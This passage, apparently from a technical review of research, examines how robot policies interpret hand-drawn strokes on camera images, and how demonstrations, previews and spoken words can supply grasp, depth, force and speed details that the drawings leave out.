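Long tasks are also harder to draw, because the picture goes out of date once objects move. In one test, Mehta and colleagues had expert users teach a robot to push a bowl to the centre of a table and then place a can next to it. The users had to draw the can's destination beside a bowl that was still in its old position. With several objects, users may also lose track of which one the gripper is holding. Training on 100 drawings and 25 physical demonstrations did not give significantly different results from training on 125 physical demonstrations, but each policy had only ten attempts, too few to show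 that they were equally good.

An out-of-date image may not show the destination. To have a robot open a drawer and put clothes inside, a RoVI user draws the green and blue arrows on the same image while the drawer is still closed, so the blue arrow can end only on the front of the drawer, not inside it. GT-VLA avoids this by using the VLM to choose a new target point from the current camera image at the start of each skill. A user could also draw each step after the robot finishes the previous one, but would then have to stay with the robot.

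### Repetition and conditions

The instruction "wipe until the table is clean" sets a condition that the robot has to check as it works. A user who draws four wiping passes is guessing how many the table will need. If the stain is gone after two, the other two are unnecessary, and if it is still there after four, the drawing doesn't show whether to continue.

In a program, wiping a table until it is clean would be a loop that checks the table after each pass. RoVI has no symbol for a loop. A designer could add one, such as a circular arrow for "repeat", but the drawing would still have to show when to stop. For wiping, a photograph of a clean table could do that. A condition such as "if the cup is empty, fill it first" would be harder to draw, because the user doesn't know in advance which of two courses of action the robot will need to take.

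Gu and colleagues note that their policy follows a drawing as well as it can, but that the user can't mark where it must follow the line strictly, such as near fragile objects.

GT-VLA's progress estimate comes closest to an "until" condition, because it ends a skill when the skill looks complete in the camera image. Zhong and colleagues didn't train it on wiping. To learn when to stop wiping, it would probably need demonstrations that end with a clean table after different numbers of passes.

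## How learned policies fill in what the drawing omits

When a stroke determines only part of a motor command, a learned policy fills in the rest from patterns in its demonstrations. Let o be the camera image, s the stroke, and z the values that the stroke omits, such as the type of grasp. If z has only a few possible values, behaviour cloning moves the policy towards

π(a | o, s) = Σ p(z | o, s) × π(a | o, s, z)

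where a is the action and the sum runs over the values of z. The weight p(z | o, s) is the share of demonstrators who chose z when the scene and the line looked like this. The network doesn't work out z as a separate step. The formula describes what its output approaches with enough data.

Suppose the demonstrators gripped 90 percent of cups from above and 10 percent from the side, and both grasps leave the same line on the image. When a user draws a stroke from the cup to the bowl, the policy will usually grasp from above because the demonstrators usually did. That works for moving the cup, but pouring needs the side grasp. A user who wants to pour half the time will get the wrong grasp for almost half of their strokes.

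The shape of the line can shift these odds. By Bayes' rule, p(z | o, s) is proportional to p(s | o, z) × p(z | o). Suppose the line reaches the cup at a shallow angle in 20 percent of grasps from above and 80 percent of grasps from the side. Drawing a shallow approach then raises the chance of a side grasp from 10 percent to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31 percent. A shallow line is four times as common in side grasps, but a grasp from above is still more likely because the demonstrations contain so many more of them.

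### Blending alternatives or choosing one

A policy trained on the squared error between predicted and recorded actions outputs the average action, for the same reason that L2D2's depth map puts each pixel at an average position. For example, a gripper can point straight down (90 degrees) to grasp a cup from above or stay level (0 degrees) to grasp it from the side. With nine grasps from above for every one from the side, the average is 81 degrees, which might still work. With equal numbers, it is 45 degrees, and the gripper would probably hit the rim. Similarly, averaging a path to the left of a milk carton with one to the right gives a path through the carton.

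Other policies choose one alternative. Zhong and colleagues use flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into an action in small steps. Training mixes a recorded action A with noise ε to get (1 − λ)A + λε, where λ is the share of noise, and the network learns to predict the direction ε − A. This loss is also a squared error, so the network predicts a blend of the directions for both grasps while the mixture is mostly noise. As the noise shrinks, the partly formed action gets closer to one grasp, and the remaining steps lead there.

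The result depends on the initial noise. If the policy has learned the demonstrators' proportions, about one stroke in ten will produce a side grasp, and the same stroke on the same scene can produce different grasps. If the software always picks the most probable action, the robot will be more predictable, but this user will never get a side grasp.

### Where filling in helps

RT-Trajectory's advantage over a planner that follows the path literally was largest on rough paths. Gu and colleagues also report results for towel folding and the 2.5D version.

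| Source of the path | Task | Planner | Policy, 2D | Policy, 2.5D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand videos | Pick up an object | 42% | 94% | 100% |
| Hand videos | Fold a towel | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Generated code | Pick up an object | 83% | 89% | 89% |
| Generated code | Open a drawer | 71% | 60% | 60% |

Software found points on the thumb and index finger in the videos, used a depth map to locate them in 3D, and treated them as the two fingers of a gripper. Errors in the hand tracking or the depth map carried over into the planner's motion. The 2D policy worked from a wobbly line and a live view of the object, without the measured depths, and had learned from thousands of demonstrations how a gripper closes on something. The towel result is much weaker evidence because there were only four videos.

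Gu and colleagues attribute the policy's small lead on generated picking paths to its ability to adapt to details such as the object's orientation. They don't explain why the planner led on drawers. One likely reason is that the planner received the gripper angles specified by the code, while the policy had to infer them. Missing height is a less likely cause, because the 2.5D version did no better. The difference could also be chance, because percentages like these can come from fewer than ten attempts.

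The policy can also produce motions that were not in its training data. In one test, the drawing showed the gripper moving down to pick up a bottle. The most similar training motions were all of closing a middle drawer, and none went low enough, but the policy still followed the drawing down to the bottle.

### Guesses the user can't see

Unlike a planner, a policy produces a motion even when a value is missing. The screen doesn't show that the policy has chosen a grasp from above, or that a different grasp was nearly as likely, so the user sees the choice only when the gripper comes down.

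The policy also follows the line only approximately. This helps when the line is shaky, but if the user carefully routes the gripper around a wine glass, the policy may cut the corner, and RT-Trajectory has no mark the user can draw to prevent this.

Users can learn to draw lines that lead to better guesses, which Gu and colleagues compare to rewording a prompt for a language model. In their example, a robot that has to put an apple on one level of a tiered stand fails with a poor drawing and succeeds with a better one in the same scene. For placing an object high up, they recommend drawing a line that rises above the target and then comes down to it. This probably works because a line that only goes up the image could also mean moving deeper into the scene, while one that rises and then drops looks more like the demonstrations in which the gripper lowered an object onto something.

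A trick like this may not work on another policy. Gu and colleagues selected their test drawings by trying them on one policy. In some scenes they found no drawing that worked, but policies trained with different random seeds sometimes succeeded there with the last drawing tried. Two policies with the same design and demonstrations can therefore respond differently to the same drawing, and a user may have to relearn the tricks after an update.

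### How GT-VLA balances the trace and the scene

Zhong and colleagues' GT-VLA tries to control how much the policy relies on the line. Its action policy receives the camera image with a trace drawn on top, leading to a target point that a VLM has chosen. During training, the software alters some of these images in three ways:

- It hides the scene and leaves only the trace, so the policy has to obey the trace instead of repeating what it remembers about the scene.
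- It removes the trace, so the policy has to judge depth and contact from the scene.
- It shifts and bends the trace smoothly, so the policy can cope with imperfect traces from the network that draws them.

Zhong and colleagues trained their policy on one part of LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, and tested it on three other parts, with 500 attempts on each. They left out each alteration in turn and also tried giving the policy the target point without a trace. For comparison, they trained three existing systems on the same data. AtomicVLA has a separate module for each skill but no trace, SEAL uses a VLM to check the policy's proposed actions, and π₀.₅ is the general-purpose policy that all the others build on.

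| System | New goals | New arrangements | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GT-VLA | 39% | 51% | 42% | 44% |
| Without hiding the scene | 38% | 29% | 24% | 31% |
| Without removing the trace | 37% | 42% | 21% | 33% |
| Without bending the trace | 35% | 41% | 24% | 33% |
| Target point, no trace | 32% | 40% | 21% | 31% |
| AtomicVLA | 30% | 47% | 25% | 34% |
| SEAL | 31% | 45% | 6% | 27% |
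| π₀.₅ | 16% | 30% | 2% | 16% |

The trace helped only when the training included all three alterations. When any one was missing, GT-VLA did about as well as AtomicVLA, which has no trace. Hiding the scene made almost no difference for new goals but added 22 percentage points for new arrangements, perhaps because a memorised motion is most harmful when the objects have moved. Zhong and colleagues' confidence intervals for these figures account only for the limited number of attempts, not for how the score could change if the same version were trained again.

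GT-VLA, trained on 299 demonstrations, succeeded more often on a real arm than π₀.₅ and AtomicVLA in all five groups of pick-and-place tasks. Its lead over AtomicVLA grew with the number of skills in the task.

Zhong and colleagues then assigned each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. Depending on the test, between 0.6 and 8.3 percent of failures occurred because the policy didn't follow the trace. In simulation, the most common cause was a bad trace, which accounted for 36.5 percent of failures. Ambiguity between two and three dimensions caused about 20 percent in every test. Since 56 percent of the simulated attempts failed, roughly one attempt in nine failed because the policy followed the line on the image but misjudged the depth. The low share of failures from not following the trace is encouraging, but it excludes attempts in which the trace was already wrong.

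They also moved the target points at random to see how much error the system could tolerate. On images 224 pixels wide, it still did well with shifts of up to 32 pixels, which usually left the point on or next to the right object. With shifts of up to 64 pixels, the point often landed on another object or on empty background, and success dropped sharply.

This tolerance is a disadvantage for a user who wants the gripper to go exactly where they mark. A policy that corrects a careless point 15 pixels from the middle of a mug may also correct a deliberate one on the rim. The test measured whether the robot completed the task, so it doesn't show how often the gripper went to the exact place marked.

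### Following the mark or following habit

A robot that completes the drawn task may have followed the drawing or done what it usually does in that scene. *LIBERO-VIFO* (Qian, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies with visual cues on the camera image, including arrows, text, hand gestures and highlighted objects. Each policy received the cues under three conditions.

With ordinary spoken-style instructions and no cue, all seven policies succeeded in at least 95 percent of attempts. When the instruction was to follow the cue, they completed the indicated task in 0 to 61 percent of attempts. With a cue and no words, they completed it in 32 to 60 percent. No policy completed the cued task when the words named a different one.

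The apparent cue-following in the last result is doubtful because one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, never completed the task when told to follow the cue, but completed it in 60 percent of attempts when given the cue but no words. Qian and colleagues warn that some of the behaviour may come from the scene rather than the cue. The benchmark doesn't include a run with neither words nor a cue, which would have shown how much comes from the scene.

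Habit can't fully explain the results, because the type of cue also mattered. Without words, OpenVLA-OFT completed the task in 83 percent of attempts with highlights but only 3 percent with arrows and other geometric symbols. The highlights may have improved its performance, or the arrows may have worsened it. These results apply only loosely to RT-Trajectory, whose policy receives no words and had to learn its tasks from the line.

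*DERAIL* (2026) provides a version of the missing control, also on LIBERO. The researchers replaced the instruction with "remain still" and added no cue. The policies often still attempted a recognisable task, and sometimes completed it. When the researchers replaced the camera image with a constant one, success fell almost to zero. The policies evidently based much of their behaviour on how the scene looked.

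The main experiment changed the instruction while the robot was moving. π₀.₅ completed the new task in 90 percent of attempts when the change came after 10 steps, but in only 34 percent when it came after 25. By then the gripper was often close to the first object, and in the demonstrations, a gripper close to an object nearly always goes on to grasp it. In the formula, the new image o had made one value of z almost certain. A user who redraws a stroke halfway through a grasp might have the same problem, although the experiment tested only words.

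The researchers reduced the problem without retraining. In the simplest version of their method, the software asks the policy for an action under both the new and the old instruction, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_new + 0.6 × (a_new − a_old)

Suppose the new target is on the left, but the policy still moves the arm 2 cm to the right, compared with 3 cm under the old instruction. The correction reduces this movement toward the old target to 1.4 cm. In one simulated test with π₀, this correction raised the success rate from 7 to 35 percent. The full method, which also steers away from other tasks whose usual paths pass nearby, reached 45 percent. On a real arm, the full method raised successes from 22 to 52 out of 80.

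The same idea might work for strokes. GT-VLA's policy has learned to act both with and without a trace, so software could compute both actions and exaggerate the difference. If the two actions were the same, that would suggest the trace was having no effect at that moment. Zhong and colleagues did not try this.

*Proprioceptive Sketches as Long-Horizon Intent for Generative Action Policies* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that first sketches the rest of its motion as a smooth curve of joint angles, then produces the next few commands. In one scene, two arms had to pass a loaf of bread around a barrier. To measure the sketch's effect more directly, the researchers kept the camera image fixed, swapped in a different sketch, and measured how far the left gripper's predicted position moved at the eighth command, about a second ahead.

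| Change | Shift in predicted position |
|---|---|
| Another sketch of the same route | 1.5 mm |
| New random noise for the commands | 8.5 mm |
| A sketch of the route on the other side of the barrier | 10.5 mm |

The commands clearly depended on the route in the sketch, but changing the noise altered them almost as much as changing the route, so the sketch left much of the motion undetermined. The test covered only one moment of one task and used sketches the policy had made itself. A similar test with hand-drawn strokes would be easy to run by keeping the scene and noise the same and changing only the line.

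Better performance alone doesn't prove that a policy uses its sketch. In a simulated pushing task, Wang and colleagues measured the fraction of the target area that the pushed block covered. The average was 0.69 without sketches and 0.79 with them. A version that learned to produce sketches but couldn't use them when choosing commands scored 0.75. More than half of the gain may therefore have come from what the network learned by predicting sketches, though each version was trained only once.

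### Showing the guess before the robot moves

A preview could show the user what the policy is about to do. Many policies plan only a short batch of commands, so the plan may end before the side grasp or the tilt over the bowl. Wang and colleagues' sketches cover the whole remaining motion, and their software can draw them on a camera image. In the bread task, the sketch showed the arms' paths to the meeting point while the commands were still close to the starting position.

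However, drawing the preview on one camera image removes the depth again. The previewed line might match the user's own while the gripper headed for the wrong height. The joint angles in the sketch determine each gripper's position and orientation, so a program could instead show a moving 3D model of the arm or a view from the side. The sketch leaves out the gripper's opening and the timing, so the program would have to get those from somewhere else. The robot also makes a new sketch as it goes, so the motion can change after the user has approved it. Wang and colleagues' experiments measure how well the robot performs, but don't test whether people can spot a mistake in a preview.

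A policy that samples motions could offer the user several to choose from, but it would offer them in proportion to its training data. If one grasp in ten in that data is from the side, five samples contain no side grasp 59 percent of the time, and it takes 29 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Software would have to group similar samples so that the user didn't have to look through about 26 nearly identical grasps from above.

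*DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) tested this kind of choice with software in place of a user. A separate model predicted the outcome of each sampled action, and the robot took the action whose predicted outcome looked most like photographs of the desired result. For small objects in random positions, choosing among samples worked no better than running the policy without this selection. Du and Song also point out that when the gripper is close to an object, all the samples may lead to the same behaviour. A menu would therefore have to appear early in the motion.

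Du and Song's own method steers the policy while it is turning noise into an action. At each step, the software nudges the action so that its predicted outcome looks more like photographs of the desired one. When the researchers kept only 1 percent of the training examples of turning on a switch, the robot still turned it on in 40 percent of attempts, more often than when the software chose among samples. On a real arm, the method got a policy to pick up a red cup hidden behind a grey one in 80 percent of attempts, although the policy normally took the nearer cup. But Du and Song acknowledge that it is hard to specify how the robot should reach an outcome; a photograph of water in a bowl, for example, doesn't show which way to hold the cup while pouring.

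The robot could also ask the user when its samples differ, depending on how serious a mistake would be. If 10 percent of the samples differ from the rest, a wrong choice would take two minutes to clean up, and a question takes five seconds, then guessing loses an average of 12 seconds and asking is better. If the cup is empty and either grasp will do, asking only wastes the user's time. The software therefore has to recognise which differences matter. Samples that pass a carton on different sides are many centimetres apart, but the user may not care which side the robot takes.

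Disagreement among sampled actions is also a poor measure of what the user wants, because it depends on the demonstrations. If the demonstrators gripped every cup from above, the samples will all agree on that grasp, and the robot will use it without asking, even for pouring, where it is wrong. A policy that outputs an average action has no samples to compare. The software could train several such policies with different random seeds and compare their actions, but they would all have learned from the same demonstrations.

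## Adding demonstrations, corrections and words to a drawing

With extra marks and views, the user has to supply every missing quantity on the screen. The user could instead keep the drawing simple and show the robot the task a few times, or add words such as "gently" or "from the side". In L2D2, by Mehta and colleagues, users still set the gripper's orientation and opening on the drawing, but a few physical demonstrations supply the depth and show how objects behave.

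### How L2D2 learns a task

L2D2 learns one task at a time:

1. The user names the objects that matter, such as "bowl". An object detector called Detic finds them in a photograph of the scene and traces their outlines.
2. Software moves the objects to random places in the picture and paints over the gaps they leave.
3. The user draws the motion on each new picture.
4. Software converts the drawings into positions in the room and treats the step from each position to the next as the action to copy. Behaviour cloning then produces a first policy.
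5. The robot tries the task, and the user corrects its arm by hand or teleoperates new demonstrations.
6. Software uses these recordings to correct the map from pixels to positions, converts the old drawings again and retrains the policy on them.
7. Training continues on the physical recordings alone.

Moving objects digitally gives the policy examples with the bowl in many places on the table, without anyone moving a real bowl. The edited pictures don't have to be very realistic, because the policy receives features such as the object's position instead of the picture.

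Mehta and colleagues train on the drawings first and then on the demonstrations, because the drawings greatly outnumber them. Suppose the gripper is just above a cube. In 50 drawings, the next action is to rise by 1 cm, because the converted path is too high and the simulated cube sticks to the gripper anyway. In ten demonstrations, the next action is to go down by 2 cm. A policy trained on all 60 examples together would minimise its squared error by choosing the average, (50 × 1 − 10 × 2)/60, which is 0.5 cm upwards, and it would miss the cube. Training on the demonstrations last can move the policy towards the correct action.

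This order also has a risk, because too much training on ten demonstrations could make the policy forget what it learned from the drawings about other parts of the table. The researchers say that mixing the data biased the policy towards the drawings in practice, but they don't report a comparison of the two methods.

The demonstrations don't fill every gap, because L2D2 records the robot's position, orientation and gripper opening but not its force.

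### Tests with expert users

In the first experiment, experts taught a robot arm to lift a cube and to push a bowl to the centre of a table. Each method received 60 examples per task, which for L2D2 meant 50 drawings and ten physical demonstrations. Mehta and colleagues tested each policy with the object in ten positions. They awarded half the points for reaching the object, so a robot that reached every cube but lifted none would score 50 percent.

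| L2D2 compared with | Lifting a cube | Pushing a bowl |
|---|---|---|
| 60 teleoperated demonstrations | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Copy of RT-Trajectory, 60 drawings with heights | L2D2 better | No significant difference |
| Copy of Sketch-to-Skill, 60 pairs of drawings | L2D2 better | L2D2 better |
| L2D2's drawings alone | L2D2 better | L2D2 better |
| L2D2's ten demonstrations alone | L2D2 better | No significant difference |

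Adding drawings to the ten demonstrations clearly helped only with the cube. The cube could start anywhere on the table, so the policy probably needed the greater variety of positions in the drawings.

With only ten attempts per policy, a statistical test can miss a large difference. If one robot succeeded nine times out of ten and another six times, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.3. For the longer task with a bowl and a can, Mehta and colleagues report t(18) = 11.37 and p = 0.441. A t value that large would indicate a highly significant difference, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

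The copies of the two rival systems also differed from the originals. Each copy learned to interpret drawings from 160 extra demonstrations, while Gu and colleagues trained the original RT-Trajectory on about 73,000. The original RT-Trajectory follows a new drawing each time, but in this comparison the robot carried out each drawing once, and the recordings were used to train an ordinary policy. The copy of Sketch-to-Skill left out the original's reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore mainly measures ways of collecting training data, not the best each system can do.

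### Tests with novices

The 12 novices taught the robot to scoop from a bowl and to put a block in a bin. They gave five examples for each task and method. With L2D2, four were drawings and one was a physical demonstration. In the block task, reaching the block, lifting it and carrying it to the bin each earned a third of the points.

L2D2 beat both rival drawing methods and did not differ significantly from teleoperation (p = 0.69 for scooping and 0.14 for the block). However, Mehta and colleagues pooled the examples from all 12 people, so they trained the L2D2 policy for each task on 48 drawings and 12 demonstrations. The study doesn't show what one novice could teach with four drawings and one demonstration.

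Participants spent significantly less time with L2D2 than with any other method. If a drawing takes half as long as a demonstration, four drawings and one demonstration should take about 60 percent as long as five demonstrations, which fits the reported figure of less than 75 percent. Mehta and colleagues also say that L2D2 saves 20 minutes per 100 examples, which would mean a demonstration takes roughly 30 seconds and a drawing about 15.

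Eight of 12 participants preferred drawing to teleoperation. This is weak evidence of a real preference, because a split at least this uneven would occur 39 percent of the time if people had none. The preference among drawing methods is much clearer, with 11 of 12 choosing L2D2.

Participants reported that L2D2 took less effort than all the other methods and was about as easy and intuitive as teleoperation. Mehta and colleagues think it took less effort because participants didn't have to move objects by hand. If so, part of L2D2's advantage over the other drawing methods came from the rearranged pictures rather than from how it supplies depth. Giving users of the two-view method similar pictures would test this, although the software would have to move each object consistently in both views.

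The competing methods failed for different reasons. With RT-Trajectory, participants wrote that "specifying the height of keypoints is not clear", and they chose heights that made the robot miss the block or fail to turn the spoon. With Sketch-to-Skill, mismatched drawings led to poor paths in the block task.

Neither of the methods compared with L2D2 let users enter a rotation, so the block task compares the ways of supplying depth more fairly. L2D2's lead on that task may still come partly from the real grasps in its training data. *Sketch-to-Skill* itself suggests combining sketches with a small amount of teleoperated data for more sophisticated tasks.

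### What a few words can add

Words can name quantities that a stroke leaves out. "Gently" refers to force, "slowly" to speed and "from the side" to orientation. None of them gives a number, so the robot needs a rule or training examples to convert them into numbers.

"From the side" works well with a drawn line because each supplies something different. Suppose the user draws the direction in which the gripper should point, at an angle α in the image (measured clockwise from the right), and the camera is distant and tilted 45 degrees downwards. The line alone leaves open how far the gripper tilts away from the viewer. If "from the side" means that the gripper stays level, the tilt φ has to satisfy

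tan φ = −sin α

A line pointing straight down the picture then gives φ = −45 degrees, which means that the gripper is level and reaches from behind the cup. With "from above", the same line would mean that the gripper points straight down. The words specify the tilt, so the user doesn't have to draw the line at the right length, but they don't specify the gripper's roll about its own axis.

*Tabero* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) taught a policy to match its grip force to words like "gently". The researchers replayed simulated demonstrations with different gripper stiffnesses, because a stiffer gripper squeezes harder for the same command. They added "gently" or "softly" to the instructions for low-force runs and "firmly" or "tightly" for high-force ones. The policy learned to output a grip force along with each position, and a controller adjusted the gripper's width until sensors on the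 fingertips measured that force.

| Words in the instruction | In training | Grip force |
|---|---|---|
| Gently, softly | Yes | 3.7 N |
| Lightly | No | 14.5 N |
| Forcefully | No | 18.1 N |
| Firmly, tightly | Yes | 32.4 N |

The familiar words changed the force almost ninefold, although the robot completed fewer tasks with the gentle ones. The unfamiliar words produced forces in the right order, but only 3.6 N apart. A user who said "lightly" would get about four times the force of "gently" and couldn't tell that from the instruction. The test involved no drawing, so it shows only that words can control force when the training data link the two.

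Even a familiar word may lead to a grip force that doesn't suit the object. A 3.7 N grip puts about 1.9 N on each of the two fingers, while the egg in the VisForce experiments broke at 1.0 N per finger. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different hands and different ways of measuring force.

The labels also determine which tasks a word can affect. *Tacinf* (2026) uses the same labelling method but adds no adverb to tasks that need a lot of force, such as wiping a blackboard. A policy trained only on such data would have no examples of "wipe gently" for a blackboard. Labels can also come from asking people. In *Cross-modality Force and Language Embeddings for Natural Human-Robot Communication* (2025), ten participants turned phrases into forces and forces into phrases. This captures how people use the words, but a robot would still need information about how much force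 a particular object can bear.

### Words that adjust a motion already planned

Relative instructions such as "slower" only make sense if there is an existing value to change. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe BRIDGE, a system for robots that physically assist people. It starts with a planned path that has a speed and a force at every point. A language model converts what the user says into factors that multiply those values. "Go slower" halves the speed, and other plain requests to raise or lower a value also change it by a factor of two. No single request can change a value by more than a factor of three.

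The user can also limit a change to one part of the body. If they ask for an increase by a factor k near the wrist, the factor at a distance d from the wrist is

1 + (k − 1) × exp(−d²/(2σ²))

with σ = 7 cm. For k = 2, the robot presses twice as hard at the wrist, 1.6 times as hard 7 cm away and 1.1 times as hard 14 cm away.

If a request is unclear, such as "This doesn't feel good", BRIDGE asks what the user wants. In a study with 18 older adults and three assistive tasks, participants changed the robot's position, speed and force while it moved. They also rated the system as more interactive and transparent when it replied than when it made changes silently.

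A plain stroke has no speed or force values to multiply. BRIDGE's method could work with drawings if software first converted the stroke into a path with a default speed and force, which the user then adjusted by voice. If a policy produces commands directly, its defaults are whatever it learned from its demonstrations, which the user may never have seen.

Words can also override the drawing, as they overrode visual cues in the LIBERO-VIFO tests. A system that combines the two needs a rule for resolving conflicts, or it could ask the user, as BRIDGE does when it can't interpret a request.

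### Sketches and optional words in AnyUser

*AnyUser* describes a household system in which the user sketches on a photograph and can add a phrase such as "wipe countertop avoiding plant". The software cuts the sketch into segments, starting a new one at any turn sharper than 30 degrees or after half a metre. For each segment, a neural network combines the line with the photograph and the words, and chooses one of seven actions:

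- move forward,
- turn 45 or 90 degrees, to the left or right (four actions),
- check the space under an obstacle,
- cover an area in a zigzag.

A separate program converts the chosen action into commands for the particular robot.

None of the seven actions specifies a grasp, a force or a speed. "Wipe gently" therefore can't select a lighter action, because there isn't one. Fixed settings determine much of the motion instead, such as forward steps of 5 cm and a check for obstacles within 30 cm. The researchers based the 30 cm on a speed v of 0.30 m/s, using the stopping distance

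v²/(2a) + vt + δ

with a braking deceleration a of 0.60 m/s², a delay t of 0.1 seconds and a sensor margin δ of 10 cm. This comes to about 20 cm (the published figure is 25 cm). At twice the speed it would be 46 cm, so a system that obeyed "go faster" would also have to look further ahead.

The researchers tested the network on HouseholdSketch, their collection of 35,000 sketched tasks. It completed 74.6 percent of short tasks, whose sketches had up to two corners, but only 46.7 percent of long tasks, whose sketches had six or more. They then removed the inputs one at a time.

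| Input | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Photograph, sketch, words and live camera | 60.9% |
| Without the user's words | 59.4% |
| Without the photograph | 41.3% |
| Without the sketch | 32.1% |

Removing the words lowered performance by only 1.5 percentage points, but this is weak evidence about words in general. The network still received a fixed text that listed the seven actions and some safety rules. The words could also influence only the choice among those actions, so any benefit for force, grasp or speed couldn't show up in the test.

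In a study with real robots, 32 people specified two cleaning tasks, mopping around a table and wiping part of a tabletop. One group of eight had to use sketches without words, to simulate people who can't speak.

| Group | Average time to specify a task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 to 80 | 62.5 s | 90.0% |
| Sketches only | 55.1 s | 93.8% |
| Little experience with technology | 68.3 s | 85.7% |
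| Comparison group | 49.8 s | 96.4% |

The group without words did about as well as the others. Both tasks used flat surfaces, and the cleaning tool was already attached or in the gripper, so most of the quantities that words could have supplied were already fixed.

Some other published results call for caution. *AnyUser* reports that 92 percent of elderly participants could specify cleaning tasks within three attempts, against 48 percent with a conventional tablet interface, but its description of the user study doesn't include a tablet interface. An appendix gives an overall completion rate of 74.2 percent, which would require nearly all of the tasks to be short. The captions of the main charts describe the error bars as "simulated", so the bars don't measure how much the results varied.

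### What each addition costs the user

| Addition | What the user has to do | How often | Difficulty found in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed heights | Estimate heights at key points | Every drawing | Novices chose the wrong heights |
| Second view | Draw the same motion again | Every drawing | The two drawings didn't match |
| Demonstrations | Move the arm and reset the objects | Several times per task | Each took about twice as long as a drawing |
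| Words | Say or type a phrase | Whenever needed | Unfamiliar words produced unexpected forces |

At 15 seconds per drawing and 30 per demonstration, L2D2's 50 drawings and ten demonstrations would take 17.5 minutes. Sixty teleoperated demonstrations would take 30 minutes, and so would 60 motions each drawn from two views. These are rough estimates based on the novices' overall times, and they leave out the time to set up the camera and watch the robot's first attempts.

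L2D2 needs no further drawings once the policy works, so 17.5 minutes of teaching is reasonable for a robot that will scoop cereal every morning. It would be far too long for pouring one cup of water. A policy that follows a new stroke each time, with a word or a typed height where necessary, suits a one-off task better, but only because someone else has already collected the demonstrations that trained it.

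The design of the interface also affects how long it takes to instruct a robot. In *ImageInThat* (2025), users show the robot what to do by moving objects within a picture, and the software writes a caption for each change. Participants took 64.8 percent less time to give instructions with the system than without it, and they were more confident that a robot would understand them. A similar caption beside a stroke could read "grasp from above, medium force", and the user could correct it before the arm moves.

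Which method takes the least effort also depends on the user. Someone who can't speak may prefer to draw a second view or set a slider, while someone with limited use of their hands may find words far easier than guiding a robot arm through ten demonstrations.
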